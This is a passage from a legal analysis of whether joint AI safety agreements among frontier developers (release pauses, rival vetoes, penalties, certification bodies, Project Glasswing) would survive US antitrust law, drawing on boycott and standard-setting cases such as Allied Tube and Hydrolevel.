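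Developers could make this argument for some restrictions. Suppose they give one another's safety researchers access to their unreleased models. Each might refuse to take part unless the others promised not to copy what they saw. They might also need every participant to delay its release until the joint tests were finished, since results on a model already in use would come too late. These limits support the research and end when it does. The research does not depend on a promise to withhold a capability for two years, or until three of the four developers consent, and such a promise continues after the testing is over.

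Experience suggests that much joint testing needs no restriction on release. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's models. Felstead considers it a shortcoming that these models were already public. A plaintiff would cite the exercise as proof that the companies can cooperate on safety while competing on release dates. The developers could reply that testing an unreleased model is riskier for its owner. That is true, but the risk is a better reason for secrecy than for delay.

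How the developers describe their agreement also affects this argument. According to the French technology site Clubic, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, thinks the developers put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown, which made reduced output sound like the aim. They could instead have presented shared safety protocols as the project and slower releases as a consequence. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own schedule. The second is legally safer because the companies promise less.

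### Preventing a catastrophe as a gain in output

In a LinkedIn post that Clubic summarizes, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, wrote that agreements preventing a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary-restraints doctrine protects them. Preventing a severe accident could plausibly increase output. If a released model helped criminals shut down payment systems for a month, many businesses would produce nothing, and governments might ban whole classes of AI product. Customers could end up with less AI over ten years than if the developers had waited six months.

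This argument is attractive because it relies on output, a measure that judges already accept. In *Board of Regents*, increased output would have been a good defense if the NCAA could have proved it. Developers would find this harder to prove. They would need evidence of how likely the accident was, how much output it would destroy, and how far their agreement reduced its likelihood. In the hypothetical scheme, developers outside the agreement hold 15% of the market and remain free to release an equally dangerous model. The four in the agreement would also have to explain why each could not refuse to release its own model independently.

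Some of the benefits would also fall outside the market where the agreement restrains competition. A hospital that avoids a cyberattack benefits from the agreement, but it may not be a customer in the market for frontier models. In a 1963 bank merger case, the Supreme Court refused to let benefits in one market excuse harm to competition in another. It is less settled whether that rule applies fully to agreements under Section 1. If it does, the developers would have to rely on benefits to buyers of AI, such as a lower chance that regulators will take the product away from those buyers.

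*Professional Engineers* is the greatest difficulty for Lawrence's argument, because the Society could also have said that collapsed bridges reduce output. Lawrence treats safety as a means to more production, which the Society did not, but the developers would still be asking a judge to find that competition among them leads to disaster. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, since its risks are catastrophic, widely spread and borne mostly by people who are not party to any sale. Ordinary competition does little to protect those people. Clubic reports Mark Zuckerberg's view that developers have every reason to fix their own models because customers will never buy a dangerous product. That is persuasive when a model endangers its customers, but much less so when customers could use it to harm others.

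Yet the 1978 opinion mentions harm to "the public at large" as well as to buyers, and a bridge collapse can kill people who never hired an engineer. The size of the possible harm is a better distinction. A judge who was convinced that thousands of lives were at stake would look hard for a way to uphold the agreement. But developers cannot count on getting such a judge, and a court that applied the per se rule would not consider evidence of the danger.

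### Buyers who cannot judge the danger

*California Dental* suggests another defense, that a safety rule helps buyers who cannot assess a product for themselves. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, develops this defense by comparing AI developers with the learned professions. It says that to avoid per se treatment, a professional rule must come from a professional body, must not directly affect prices or output, and must try to correct a market failure, such as clients' ignorance of what they are buying. The paper suggests that an ethical standard forbidding members to build unsafe AI could plausibly meet all three conditions. It presents this only as a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, and does not predict that a court would accept the argument or that the standard would survive rule-of-reason review.

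AI has no professional body comparable to the American Medical Association or the American Bar Association. Engineers could set one up, and a rule about what an individual engineer may do in good conscience would look more like professional ethics than a contract between four companies would. But if those companies employed most of the members and wrote the rule, a court would probably treat the rule as the companies' own.

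The condition about output is harder to meet, because a duty not to build a model takes a product off the market, while a duty to tell customers how a model performed in safety tests leaves every model on sale. The argument for correcting customers' ignorance is also weakest for the capabilities that worry people most. A company may well fail to notice that a model gives unreliable legal advice, but a criminal who wants a model that can break into bank computers already understands the product, and telling him more about it will not protect the bank.

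A federation of Indiana dentists lost a similar case in 1986. Its members had refused to send patients' x-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers who relied on x-rays alone would deny necessary treatment. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason and rejected this argument because it assumed that buyers with more information would make dangerous choices. Under these cases, a rule has a fair chance of being upheld if it gives buyers information and a poor chance if it makes the choice for them.

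### Public aims and agreements on quality

Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former senior official in the Antitrust Division, disagrees with Lawrence. He warns of quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. Clubic gives his example as an agreement not to deploy safety measures. The laboratories want nearly the opposite, but an agreement not to deploy new capabilities fits the same description. The subscribers suing Anthropic and its rivals make essentially this complaint. There is an old precedent from the pasta industry. When durum wheat, their main ingredient, was scarce in the early 1960s, American manufacturers held down its price by agreeing to make lower-quality pasta from a blend that was only half durum. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the agreement was illegal per se.

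The car industry's case is closer to the AI proposals, because its cooperation began as joint research for a public purpose. In the 1950s the leading American car makers agreed to work together on pollution controls and to share the resulting patents without royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the arrangement to remove any advantage in being first and had agreed to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them. The companies had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but after the state approved devices from independent suppliers in 1964, they fitted controls to the 1966 models.

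The companies settled in October 1969, without admitting anything, through a consent decree, which is a court order that the parties negotiate without a trial. The decree barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology, and it required them to license their patents without royalties. Because no court tried the facts, the decree does not bind anyone else, but it does show that enforcers are suspicious when competitors combine joint research with a common release date. AI developers would be withholding a dangerous capability, rather than a safety feature as the car makers were accused of doing, so the public interest would favor the delay. But an agreement to wait for the slowest member could also delay better safeguards, if developers normally introduce them with new models. The European Commission later fined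 car makers over a similar agreement on emissions technology.

More recent cases concern agreements that were supposed to reduce pollution. In November 2024, in *Texas v. BlackRock*, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers, over their holdings in competing coal producers. The states allege that the three joined climate initiatives and used their votes and influence as shareholders to make the producers mine less coal, and that this raised electricity costs. The asset managers deny the allegations. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states' legal theories. In August 2025 the federal judge dismissed a few state-law claims and allowed the rest of the case, including the Section 1 claim, to proceed.

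That ruling decided only that the states' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The states still had to prove an agreement and a loss of output. Even so, the case should worry AI developers who think a public purpose will deter enforcement. Reducing the use of coal has obvious benefits for people outside the coal market, but officials from both federal agencies treated an alleged agreement to reduce it as an ordinary antitrust problem.

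In July 2023, California's air regulator signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the leading makers of heavy trucks and engines and their trade association. The companies promised to follow the state's emissions rules, including its targets for selling zero-emission trucks, even if a court later struck the rules down. In return they got more time and flexibility. The FTC investigated whether the companies had agreed among themselves to sell fewer diesel trucks. It closed the investigation in August 2025 after Daimler Truck, International, Paccar, Volvo and the trade association committed not to enforce the partnership or make similar agreements. The four manufacturers had sued California to escape their promises under the partnership, and in October 2025 the state sued them for breaking those promises.

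The FTC closed its investigation without filing a complaint, so no judge ruled on its theory. The partnership was valuable to California because the companies committed to obey the rules whatever the courts decided. That commitment also made the partnership look like a private agreement, since the companies would have kept restricting sales after any legal duty to do so had ended. A safety agreement that outlasted the government request behind it would be open to the same objection. Clubic notes that such investigations can take years and require companies to hand over millions of pages of documents. Developers under that pressure might abandon a pause long before any court considered whether safety could justify it.

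## Vetoes by rivals and the law of group boycotts

The car and truck makers in these investigations had agreed on what they themselves would sell. A release veto backed by penalties can also amount to a group boycott. In a classic boycott, competitors deprive a rival of suppliers, customers or a facility it needs, sometimes by getting other firms to refuse to deal with it. American courts once condemned such agreements almost automatically. Since 1985 they have looked more closely at how much power the boycotting firms have and what they are withholding.

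### From dress designs to gas burners

In the 1930s, American dressmakers who considered their designs original were losing sales to firms that copied the dresses and sold them for less. Neither patents nor copyright covered the designs, so the dressmakers formed a guild to stop the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court described the guild's methods in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild's 176 manufacturers made more than 60% of American sales of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more, and they refused to supply any shop that sold copies. The Guild sent its members white cards naming the shops that cooperated and red cards naming those that did not. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because of the threat of a boycott. The Guild's inspectors visited shops, its tribunals decided whether a dress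 was a copy, and its auditors checked members' books. Members that sold to a red-carded shop paid heavy fines.

The Guild wanted to prove that copying hurt workers, retailers and consumers as well as designers. The FTC declined to hear much of this evidence, and the Court found no error. The Court said competitors could not combine to suppress copying even if it were unlawful in every state. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts. A release authority with a threshold, evaluators, a vote and penalties would operate much like the Guild. Its members would have a better motive than the dressmakers, but the Guild also claimed to protect the public.

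The veto in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) is closer to the one in the hypothetical scheme. The Associated Press (AP) was a news cooperative owned by the publishers of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws barred members from selling news to non-members. If a member objected to an application from a competitor in the same city, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the membership and pay a large fee. The U.S. Supreme Court held the by-laws illegal, although newspapers outside AP could buy news from other agencies.

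The Court upheld an order that let AP keep choosing its members, as long as it ignored how an applicant would affect competition with existing members. According to the Court's official summary, the trial court also kept the case open in case AP found other ways to discriminate. Developers could copy the order's main condition and forbid members to consider their own sales when they vote on a rival's model. But this rule would be hard to enforce, since a developer that wants to delay a competitor can nearly always find a safety reason.

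A boycott can be illegal even if its only victim is one small shop. Klor's sold household appliances on Mission Street in San Francisco, next door to a branch of the Broadway-Hale department stores. It alleged that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to get ten manufacturers, including General Electric and RCA, and their distributors to refuse to supply Klor's or to supply it only on poor terms. The defendants did not dispute this but pointed out that hundreds of other shops in the area sold appliances, and the lower courts dismissed the case as a "purely private quarrel". In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for trial, reasoning that a monopoly can grow by eliminating small merchants one at a time. The Court said its ruling did not cover a single trader that refuses to deal with another, or a manufacturer that gives one dealer an exclusive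 territory.

Two years later the Court applied the same rule to a safety certificate. The American Gas Association tested gas burners for safety, usefulness and durability, and put a seal of approval on those that passed. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a manufacturer had submitted a ceramic burner twice without getting the seal. It alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests were not objective, and that competing burner makers influenced them. Two gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the complaint because it described no injury to the general public. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion, but it ruled only on the complaint and did not find any of the allegations true.

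The opinion depended on the utilities' refusal to supply gas for the burner, because customers could not use it without gas, however good it was. If the association had withheld its seal but the utilities had supplied gas anyway, the manufacturer could have tried to persuade customers that the testers were wrong.

### The conditions in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*

By the 1980s judges were unsure which refusals to deal came under the per se rule. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest. It charged members and non-members the same prices but paid its profits to members as a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific believed they were punishing it for running its own wholesale business. The cooperative said it expelled Pacific for failing to report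 a change of ownership. An appeals court treated the expulsion as a per se illegal boycott because Pacific had received no procedural protection.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It described what the boycotts it had condemned per se generally had in common:

- Firms acted together to disadvantage competitors, by denying them relationships they needed or by persuading or coercing suppliers or customers to do so.
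- The boycott often cut the target off from a supply, facility or market that it needed in order to compete.
- The boycotting firms frequently had a dominant position in the market.
- They generally had no plausible argument that the refusal would increase efficiency and make the market more competitive.

A boycott can be illegal per se without having all four traits, but a company expelled from a purchasing cooperative must at least show that the cooperative has market power or unique access to something necessary for effective competition. Pacific had not tried to show either. Its sales that year were $7.6 million, compared with $5.8 million for the cooperative, and it could still buy from the cooperative at the ordinary price. On the evidence, it had lost a rebate of about $10,000 a year.

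Two footnotes in the opinion could help a developer that its rivals have punished. One explains that firms may be boycotting a competitor even if they still deal with it, when their terms are so much worse than others get that the competitor falls severely behind. Members of a safety body therefore could not escape the boycott cases by selling a disobedient developer a little computing capacity at a high price. The other footnote addresses Pacific's claim that the ownership rule was a pretext. The Court said such a motive might be troubling, but judges should consider it under the rule of reason. A developer that suspects its rivals of using safety as an excuse may therefore need a full trial to prove it.

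The following year, the Court narrowed the per se rule further in a case about Indiana dentists who had refused to send x-rays to insurers. It explained that the rule had generally applied to firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from doing business with a competitor. The dentists had put pressure on the insurers themselves and were not targeting a competitor. They still lost, because the evidence showed that they had deprived insurers of something competition would have provided. An agreement that falls outside the per se rule can therefore still be illegal.

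In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a single buyer that had switched suppliers for an allegedly dishonest reason. Discon had removed obsolete equipment for New York's telephone company. It alleged that the company had switched to a more expensive rival of Discon's, passed the extra cost on to telephone customers and received a secret rebate. The Court limited per se treatment of boycotts to agreements among direct competitors, and read *Klor's* as a case where the manufacturers had agreed with one another as well as with the store. It also required Discon to prove harm to competition, not just to itself. A small victim is therefore in a weaker position than *Klor's* seemed to suggest, unless it can prove that competitors acted together against it. A developer would have little trouble proving this if its rivals had voted to block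 its release.

### A member blocked under a rule it signed

Suppose one of the four developers in the hypothetical scheme trains a model that scores above the cyber threshold, and two of its three rivals vote against release. The developer keeps the model off the market only because of the promise it made when it joined the scheme. Nobody has refused to deal with it. Its cloud supplier still sells it capacity, its customers would buy the model, and it still receives the threat reports.

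The *Northwest Wholesale* conditions fit this case poorly. The members have a dominant position, with 85% of revenue between them, but the blocked developer has not lost any relationship it needs. A court would more naturally see the vote as a way to enforce a limit on output. That would not help the developers, since a plaintiff challenging a bare output restriction would not first have to show that the members control an essential supply.

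An output limit can be easier to defend if competitors have no discretion in applying it, which is partly why Felstead finds a shared auditor more defensible than a direct contract. A vote among rivals removes that advantage, because a member can approve an ally's model and reject a similar one from a company that threatens its sales. If every model that failed the test were blocked automatically, the developers would give up more freedom but would look less like competitors judging one another.

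The effect of a veto also depends on how easily a member can leave the agreement. If a blocked developer could resign and release its model the next day without losing anything, the veto would do little harm to customers and give the developers little protection from a dangerous model. To delay a release for longer, the agreement would need a long notice period or a penalty for leaving.

### An outsider refused a certificate

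A smaller developer outside the scheme might apply to the members' safety body for a certificate and fail to get one. Whether this harms the developer depends on what it can still do. If it can rent computing capacity and sell to anyone who wants the model, the missing certificate amounts to an unfavorable opinion from a group of competitors. The developer may lose some cautious customers, but the members have not cut it off from the market.

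*Radiant Burners* is relevant if the members agree that their cloud businesses will host only certified models. The certificate then works as the seal did, and the members control hosting that the outsider needs. The case could also be relevant if they pressed insurers or large banks to refuse uncertified models, though a bank that decides for itself to buy only certified models is just choosing a product.

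The outsider would also ask who wrote and graded the test. Competitors can shape a safety standard around their own products, as the manufacturer alleged in *Radiant Burners*. But in *Northwest Wholesale*, the U.S. Supreme Court summarized that case as one about "necessary certification", and certification was necessary because the utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. An outsider that proves the test was biased but can sell freely without passing it could sue under the rule of reason, but probably could not show a per se boycott.

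### Penalties for releasing without consent

If a member loses the vote and releases the model anyway, the scheme penalizes it by cutting off its access to threat reports and cloud capacity. Other designs might cut off its supply of chips, or its access to the app stores, phones and office software through which people reach AI models.

| What the members withhold | Whether they control it | Nearest case |
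|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | Yes, for reports the members wrote, though government agencies and security firms publish similar warnings | *Associated Press*, where members kept jointly gathered news from outsiders |
| Cloud capacity | Partly, since other companies sell it too | *Radiant Burners*, if the developer cannot find enough capacity elsewhere |
| Chips | Only if members make them or can put pressure on a company that does | *Klor's*, where a large buyer allegedly turned suppliers against a small one |
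| Distribution | Depends on which members own app stores, operating systems or office software | *Fashion Originators' Guild*, where members kept copied dresses out of shops |

Of the penalties members might impose, they could best defend cutting a company off from shared threat reports. In *Northwest Wholesale* the Court accepted that a cooperative needs reasonable rules and must be able to enforce them. A group that shares details of unpatched software flaws has good reason to exclude a company that leaks them. It has a weaker reason to exclude one that released a model too early, because releasing too early does not show that the company will mishandle the reports. Excluding it may also be bad for safety, because a developer that has just released a dangerous model probably needs to hear about attempts to misuse it more than anyone else does.

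Withholding cloud capacity is much riskier. A developer that loses it may be unable to run the models it was already selling, including those that passed every test, so the penalty could harm far more customers than the vote did. The extent of the harm depends on the alternatives. If other providers could take over the work within a few days, the members would not control anything essential. If the developer had built its systems around one member's chips and needed months to move, the members might well control something essential for long enough to ruin the business. A court would want evidence on prices, spare capacity and the time needed to switch.

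The members would have trouble finding an efficiency to justify this penalty. Shutting off a dangerous model's computing would limit the harm it could do, but that is the public-safety defense that failed for the engineers in 1978. The members could argue, probably correctly, that nobody would obey the vote without a penalty, but that only helps if the vote itself is lawful.

A cloud company that acts alone has far more freedom. It may state in its terms of service that it will not host a model with certain hacking skills, and a second provider may independently do the same. *Klor's* distinguished a single trader's refusal to deal from a group's. So developers who want some of the effect of a penalty without a boycott could each publish their own hosting rules, but not promise one another to enforce them. They would be less certain that a banned model would stay offline, since any provider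 could change its mind if offered enough money.

### Project Glasswing

A dispute over access to a powerful model has already raised the boycott question. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to a group of organizations so they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the program risked violating Section 1.

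Singh describes a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. Members may use Mythos only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and they share sensitive information and best practices with one another. She considers this clearly concerted action and argues that excluding everyone else could be a per se illegal refusal to deal. For example, Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while makers of competing browsers wait. When the model is released to the public, attackers could find those browsers easier to break into. CrowdStrike also gains an advantage over smaller security firms without access.

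Singh is also unsure how anyone decided which companies maintain "critical internet infrastructure". The group did not include OpenAI, Meta or Oracle. She recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow the model's release. She worries that the consortium could become a front for a cartel without government oversight, though she does not say it is one. She wants a check on how long the exclusivity lasts and whether security requires it.

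Anthropic has a good defense to the boycott claim. It owns the model, and a single company can generally choose its own customers. A customer that accepts early access does not, by doing so, agree that its competitors should be refused. If Anthropic made the choices and signed a separate contract with each participant, most of those contracts would be between a supplier and a customer, and under *NYNEX* a court would judge them by the rule of reason. Google's contract is harder to classify because Google also competes with Anthropic in AI models. But Google did not promise to withhold Gemini, and nothing in Singh's account suggests that it had a vote on who else could use Mythos.

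The program also has a plausible benefit that a court could count, because repairs to an operating system or browser reach everyone who installs the update, including companies that never used the model. The participants included the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software that many of the excluded firms use. But the rival browser maker in Singh's example would still need to repair its own code. To satisfy *Northwest Wholesale*, that company would have to show that access to Mythos was necessary for effective competition, and that argument would weaken as other developers released models with similar skills.

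On the boycott question, the most damaging evidence would be that participants had helped decide whom to exclude. If CrowdStrike could object to a smaller security firm's application, the program would have the same defect as AP's by-laws. Anthropic could reduce the boycott risk by publishing its admission criteria and keeping participants out of admissions decisions. The exchange of information among participants is a separate risk, which would remain even if Anthropic alone chose the participants.

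### Boycotts with social aims

The Constitution protects some political boycotts. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected a boycott of white merchants in Claiborne County, Mississippi, by Black residents who were demanding equal treatment. The Washington lawyers who refused to take new cases relied on that decision in 1990 and lost, because they stood to gain higher pay. Developers that block a competitor's model would be in the lawyers' position, since each may keep customers it would otherwise have lost to that model.

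The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to help advertisers keep their brands away from objectionable content. The alliance wrote common standards on the types of content that members should avoid funding. In August 2024 X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the federation and several large advertisers. It alleged that they had used the alliance to organize a boycott after Elon Musk bought the company, costing it billions of dollars in revenue. The federation closed the alliance within days. In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit because X had not shown an antitrust injury, meaning a loss that results from harm to competition.

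That dismissal offers AI developers little reassurance, because the companies X sued mostly buy the advertising space that X sells. A food manufacturer does not sell more food when a social network loses revenue, but a developer that votes to keep a rival's model off the market may well sell more of its own.

The FTC took up the same subject when Omnicom, one of the world's largest advertising groups, bought its competitor Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. In June 2025 the agency proposed a consent order as a condition of the merger, and it finalized the order that September. The order bars the merged company from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. The company also may not keep its own blacklist on that basis, but individual advertisers can still tell it where to place their ads.

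Because Omnicom settled, no court decided whether such an agreement would have been illegal. The order concerns political views, and the FTC might be more sympathetic to a list of models that help people break into computers. But the order distinguishes between a customer's own choice and a list that competitors apply together, much as the Court did when it condemned the dressmakers' red cards. A shared list of developers whose models no cloud company will host would fall on the wrong side of that distinction, even if every developer deserved to be on it.

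## Safety standards written by competitors

Buyers who cannot judge a product for themselves often rely on a standard. Competitors usually help write it, because they employ the people who understand the product. A standard for AI models might define a dangerous level of hacking skill, describe how to measure it, and list the safeguards that a model above that level needs. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court called agreement on a product standard "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Most lower courts nevertheless judge standards under the rule of reason.

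A good standard can increase competition by letting a small, unknown company prove that its product is safe. According to *Allied Tube*, these benefits depend on objective expert judgment and on procedures that stop members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. Without such procedures, a standard can shut out a rival or take away a product that some customers want. In a footnote, the Court adds that judges look harder at competitors who jointly enforce a standard than at those who merely agree on one, and cites the dressmakers' guild as an example.

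Federal enforcement against standard-setting bodies has been extremely rare, according to *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, an undated guide on a website sponsored by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. Most of the important cases are suits by companies whose products a committee rejected. The guide describes one exception, a case the FTC settled with Dell in 1996. Dell had helped develop a standard for personal computers without disclosing that it held a relevant patent, and then tried to enforce the patent. It agreed to treat the patent as unenforceable. An AI developer could do the same with a patented testing method, so a safety body should require its members to disclose relevant patents before it adopts a test.

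### The vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association is a private organization that publishes the National Electrical Code. In the 1980s it had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and government officials. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Code word for word. Many insurers would not cover buildings that did not comply with it, and many inspectors and contractors would not use products that fell outside it.

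The Code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. In 1980 Indian Head began selling plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit. The fear that the plastic would give off toxic fumes if a high-rise building caught fire had some scientific basis. Indian Head proposed adding plastic conduit to the 1981 Code, and one of the association's professional panels approved the proposal. It then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

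Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and its own sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. They recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies, although they had circumvented the rules, had not broken them.

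Indian Head sued under Section 1 and won before a jury, which applied the rule of reason. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. But it found that Allied had subverted the process, harmed competition and used more restrictive means than it needed to express its opposition. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, before trebling. The association later approved plastic conduit for low buildings in the 1984 Code and for all buildings in the 1987 Code.

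The finding about Allied's beliefs should worry AI developers, because a company can sincerely think a competitor's model is dangerous and still have to pay damages for how it kept the model out of a standard.

### Asking the government for a rule

The trial judge set the verdict aside under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects competitors who jointly ask the government to restrain trade. The doctrine is named after two Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the Court held that the Sherman Act does not regulate political activity. The judge thought Allied deserved the same protection because so many legislatures adopted the Code. An appeals court restored the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision by seven votes to two, as the federal government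 and many state attorneys general had asked.

The Court accepted that Allied genuinely wanted to influence legislation, and that most of the harm to Indian Head came from governments that adopted the Code. But no government had given the association any official authority, and some of its voting members stood to profit from excluding plastic. Courts presume that a government acts in the public interest, but they do not presume this of a private company.

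Wanting to influence the government does not protect every method of doing so either. If it did, the Court reasoned, competitors could fix a price and defend it as a proposal to a regulator, or restrict output to draw attention to their industry's problems and prompt Congress to act. Developers that paused together to push Congress into regulating AI would be doing much the same as the competitors restricting output.

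The damages covered only the harm that exclusion from the Code caused on its own in the market. Indian Head did not claim for sales it lost because a state had made the Code law. In 1994 another appeals court rejected such a claim from Sessions, a company that relined leaking fuel tanks, because its losses came from officials enforcing a fire code.

AI developers may lobby together for a law that requires a cyber test before release. They can testify, publish advertisements and propose a threshold, even one that favors their own models. If Congress enacts the test and it prevents a company from releasing its model, that company has no antitrust claim against the developers for lobbying. The developers lose this protection if they impose the test on one another without a law, even if they copy the text of the bill they proposed.

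Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, warned in dissent that the decision would discourage experts from speaking up, because those who best understand a product's dangers usually work for companies in the industry and a competitor could sue them for treble damages. The majority answered that its ruling covered interested parties who exercise decision-making power, and that anyone may still present accurate scientific evidence to a nonpartisan body. On that reasoning, OpenAI's engineers could explain to a safety committee why they think a Google model is dangerous, but OpenAI should not vote on whether the model passes. Allied's lawyer conceded that his client would have had no immunity if the association's rules had given steel companies a veto over changes to the Code.

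The Court ruled only on immunity. It had also agreed to consider whether packing the meeting violated the Sherman Act, but dropped that question. *Allied Tube* is therefore stronger authority on which conduct is immune as lobbying than on which voting procedures are lawful.

### The letter on fuel cut-offs

A competitor can also misuse a standard after a committee has adopted it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a version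 with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they decided to ask ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, which they expected would get a negative answer. The company sent it under another vice president's name.

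ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as usual. He treated his reply as unofficial, which let him answer without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. The reply warned that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This did not follow from the code, because a device with a delay could still stop the fuel in time if it was installed high enough.

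McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. ASME wrote back that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. It did not discover that James had helped write the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

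The other defendants settled, and ASME went to trial alone and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected its argument that it should be liable only if it had approved its volunteers' actions or the volunteers had meant to benefit ASME. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an organization is responsible for an agent who appears to outsiders to speak for it, even if he is acting only for himself or his employer. The letter had damaged Hydrolevel because it carried ASME's name. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it could avoid liability by knowing as little as possible about its committees.

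Justice Powell, in dissent, thought this was unfair to a nonprofit. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer had exposed it to treble damages. The majority left open how courts should treat a good-faith interpretation that health or safety considerations reasonably support. Congress later passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which can limit damages against a standards body.

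### Rejections that courts have allowed

A manufacturer can lose sales because of a committee's decision and still have no antitrust claim. Sucker rods are long steel rods that connect the pump at the bottom of an oil well to the machinery above ground. A company called Consolidated developed a cheaper rod made from three pieces instead of one, and in June 1981 it applied to use the American Petroleum Institute's monogram, which certifies that equipment meets the institute's specifications. A subcommittee of rod users decided that the design did not meet them. The institute licensed the monogram in April 1983, almost two years after the application, and Consolidated sued a week later.

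In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), the Fifth Circuit upheld summary judgment for the institute. The court held that an association does not commit a per se antitrust violation by publishing an unfavorable opinion of a product, as long as it does not constrain anyone to follow its advice. No law required rods to carry the institute's monogram, and oil companies were free to buy rods without it. Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of such rods in 1981.

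Consolidated's claim also failed under the rule of reason. By the time of the appeal, it no longer claimed that its competitors had conspired with the institute. It argued instead that a trade association is a "walking conspiracy" because its members are competitors acting together. The Fifth Circuit rejected this and noted that standards bodies sometimes make mistakes. The institute had also accepted another unconventional three-piece design while it was delaying Consolidated's, which made it hard to believe that it was trying to suppress new ideas.

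The court decided this case a week before the Supreme Court decided *Allied Tube*, but the decisions are easy to reconcile. Unlike Consolidated, Indian Head had proof that its competitors organized the vote against it, and it faced a Code that insurers and inspectors made hard for builders to ignore.

Large standards bodies have since faced similar suits over mobile phones. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes worldwide technical standards for mobile networks, removed a technology belonging to one of its members, Golden Bridge, from a standard. In *Golden Bridge Technology, Inc. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2008), the company sued Motorola, Ericsson, Qualcomm and others for more than $1 billion, which trebling could have raised to $3 billion, according to McKool Smith, a law firm on the defense side. Smythe (2008), in *5th Circ. Tosses Cell Phone Antitrust Suit*, reported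 that the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. Golden Bridge's evidence did not rule out that the other members had judged its technology independently.

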